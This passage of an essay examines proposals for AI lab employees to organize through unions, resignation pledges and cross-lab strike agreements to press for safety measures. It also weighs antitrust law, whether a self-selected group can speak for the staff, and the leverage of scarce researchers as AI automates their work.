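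Official recognition normally requires a majority in a secret ballot, and Alexander expects lab employees to organize without recognition. This makes sense if they expect to be a minority, but it also means they never have to find out what the rest of the staff think.

He suggests demands that affect both safety and working conditions, such as whistleblower protection, audits, and adequate staffing of safety teams. His most interesting suggestion is to campaign on recursive self-improvement, because an AI system that can do AI research would also take researchers' jobs. Colleagues who do not worry about a catastrophe might still join that campaign.

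Researchers who join to protect their jobs would make the group larger, but they might also change its goals. Suppose it starts with the 100 safety staff from the example, 90 of whom favor a slowdown. If 200 researchers then join to protect their jobs, and only a quarter of them favor a slowdown, support falls from 90 percent to 47 percent. Management could satisfy many of the newcomers with generous severance or a promise of other work, which would do nothing about the danger. The United Mine Workers fought for safer mines but against limits on carbon dioxide, and a union built on job security could likewise support some safety measures and oppose others.

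Alexander also proposes agreements between groups at different labs. Suppose OpenAI's executives want researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise build one first. OpenAI's group could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic tried to build such a model. If Anthropic's group said yes, and both companies believed it, neither would need the new design to keep up with the other.

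The agreement would work only if both groups could carry it out. Anthropic staff made up 47 percent of the July petition's first-day signers, more than any other lab's, so a group there would probably have more members to draw on. If OpenAI's group could not carry out its side, a strike at Anthropic would slow only Anthropic. Alexander acknowledges that Meta or the Chinese lab DeepSeek could still build the model, but thinks an agreement between two groups could become an industry standard or a starting point for governments.

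The main reason to negotiate through staff is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between workers less than agreements between companies. But Alexander accepts that the plan might be legally doubtful if the chief executives had quietly arranged it, or if the demand had no plausible connection to working conditions. By September 2026, both Altman and Amodei wanted labs to slow down together. Their support would make such a deal easier for staff to reach, but it would also give a court more reason to suspect that the companies were behind it.

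### A union of safety employees

An earlier proposal on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, began with a union for safety employees and ended with the idea of a pledge to resign if a company crossed agreed red lines. Its membership would be narrower than in Alexander's plan, and a formal union might have to be narrower still, because federal law excludes supervisors. The post takes that to include anyone who leads a research team. A commenter replied that supervisors need real authority, such as the power to hire, fire or discipline people, or to direct their work using independent judgment, and that leading a team is not enough by itself.

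If many team leaders fell under the exclusion, the union would lose some of the people management finds hardest to replace and colleagues are most likely to follow. In November 2023, senior managers helped spread the letter supporting Altman through the company. A pledge avoids this problem because anyone can sign it.

The post also discusses ways to make resigning easier. Nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, so they could sponsor researchers who resign. But they would have to offer genuine jobs, possibly to dozens of people at once, and creating an organization solely for this purpose would be legally risky. Unvested equity is harder to replace. One reader said the equity problem had made organizing lab employees seem less valuable, because it was hard to imagine many of them giving up so much. Another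 replied that a union could bargain to protect unvested shares and build up a strike fund.

Outsiders could learn something about a lab from how many of its employees sign such a pledge. The post suggests that a company with no signers would find it hard to present itself as committed to safety. But a low number could also mean that employees trust their managers and see no need for the pledge, that they are indifferent, or that those who distrusted their managers have already left for another lab. Outsiders would need to ask former employees to find out which.

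### Can a self-selected group speak for the staff?

Opponents of these groups can object that an organization whose members joined because of their views has no right to speak for everyone else. They are right if the group claims to represent the workforce. If 100 safety researchers announced that the company's employees wanted a slowdown, management could survey all 1,000 employees, find that 61 percent did not, and discredit the group. The group would do better to say how many members it has and what they do.

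Staff who want speed could organize in the same way, because the law does not reserve concerted activity for those who want caution. Two engineers could just as easily found a group for faster releases, and in the example it would have 610 people to recruit from. If a minority won a slowdown, staff who want speed would have a reason to organize.

The strength of the objection depends on the demand. Whistleblower protection has almost no downside for other employees, and some of them may need it one day. A long pause could reduce the value of everyone's shares, including those of colleagues who opposed it and had no vote. A minority group therefore has a much stronger case for negotiating whistleblower protection than a long pause.

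But a majority of the staff has no special authority over a danger to the public either. If 39 percent of a company's engineers thought a bridge would fall down, the other 61 percent could not make it safe by outvoting them. The worried engineers' warning should be judged by what they know about the bridge. Safety researchers study what AI models might do, so their warning deserves attention even if the sales staff disagree. They might also be wrong, or have chosen the job because they were already worried, so officials and managers should examine their evidence and not just count them.

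The objection therefore refutes a group's claim to represent staff, but not its warning. A group that claims to speak only for its members can still be worth listening to.

### Do scarce researchers need a majority?

Alexander responds to the problem of numbers by arguing that the best researchers do not need many people behind them. He thinks a company would want to negotiate if a dozen such researchers threatened to leave, whatever the law required. Curi similarly writes that any deal to slow down that the labs strike with the White House or one another will have to satisfy their top scientists too.

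Suppose the imaginary company's next model depends on 40 of the 300 researchers. If 20 of the 40 refuse to work on it, they may delay it for months, even though they are 2 percent of the staff. The other 980 employees might all want to go ahead, but most of them could not do the missing work.

These 20 people are powerful because they are scarce, but they aren't necessarily cautious. The first employees to use this kind of power at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki and the handful of researchers who resigned on the night of Altman's dismissal, sided with him. In 2026 Pachocki published his worries about racing, which shows that the same person can push in different directions at different times.

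Those resignations also show that a few hard-to-replace researchers may not have enough leverage on their own, because the board held out until nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered to hire them. But the directors had no financial stake in OpenAI, and managers preparing to take their company public might be much more alarmed by a dozen resignations.

Safety researchers may not be as hard to do without as the argument requires. A lab needs pretraining specialists to train its next model, but it can manage without most of its safety team, at least for a while. OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety staff in October 2026 and carried on. The proposal works best if the group includes researchers who build the models, but their support for a slowdown is less certain.

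Their scarcity may not last either. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, according to the company, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Since April, the value of Anthropic's internal Claude usage at customer prices had exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock. Anthropic was describing its own product to investors, so it had a strong incentive to emphasize these figures, and writing code is a different task from deciding which experiments are worth running.

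For now, automation could increase the power of individual employees. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, according to EconoTimes. If a few engineers each direct the work of many AI agents, the company may lose more output when an engineer leaves. But once a less experienced employee or another agent can direct that work, threatening to resign will give engineers much less leverage. Alexander thinks this could begin as early as 2027, which would leave a group founded in late 2026 very little time to recruit.
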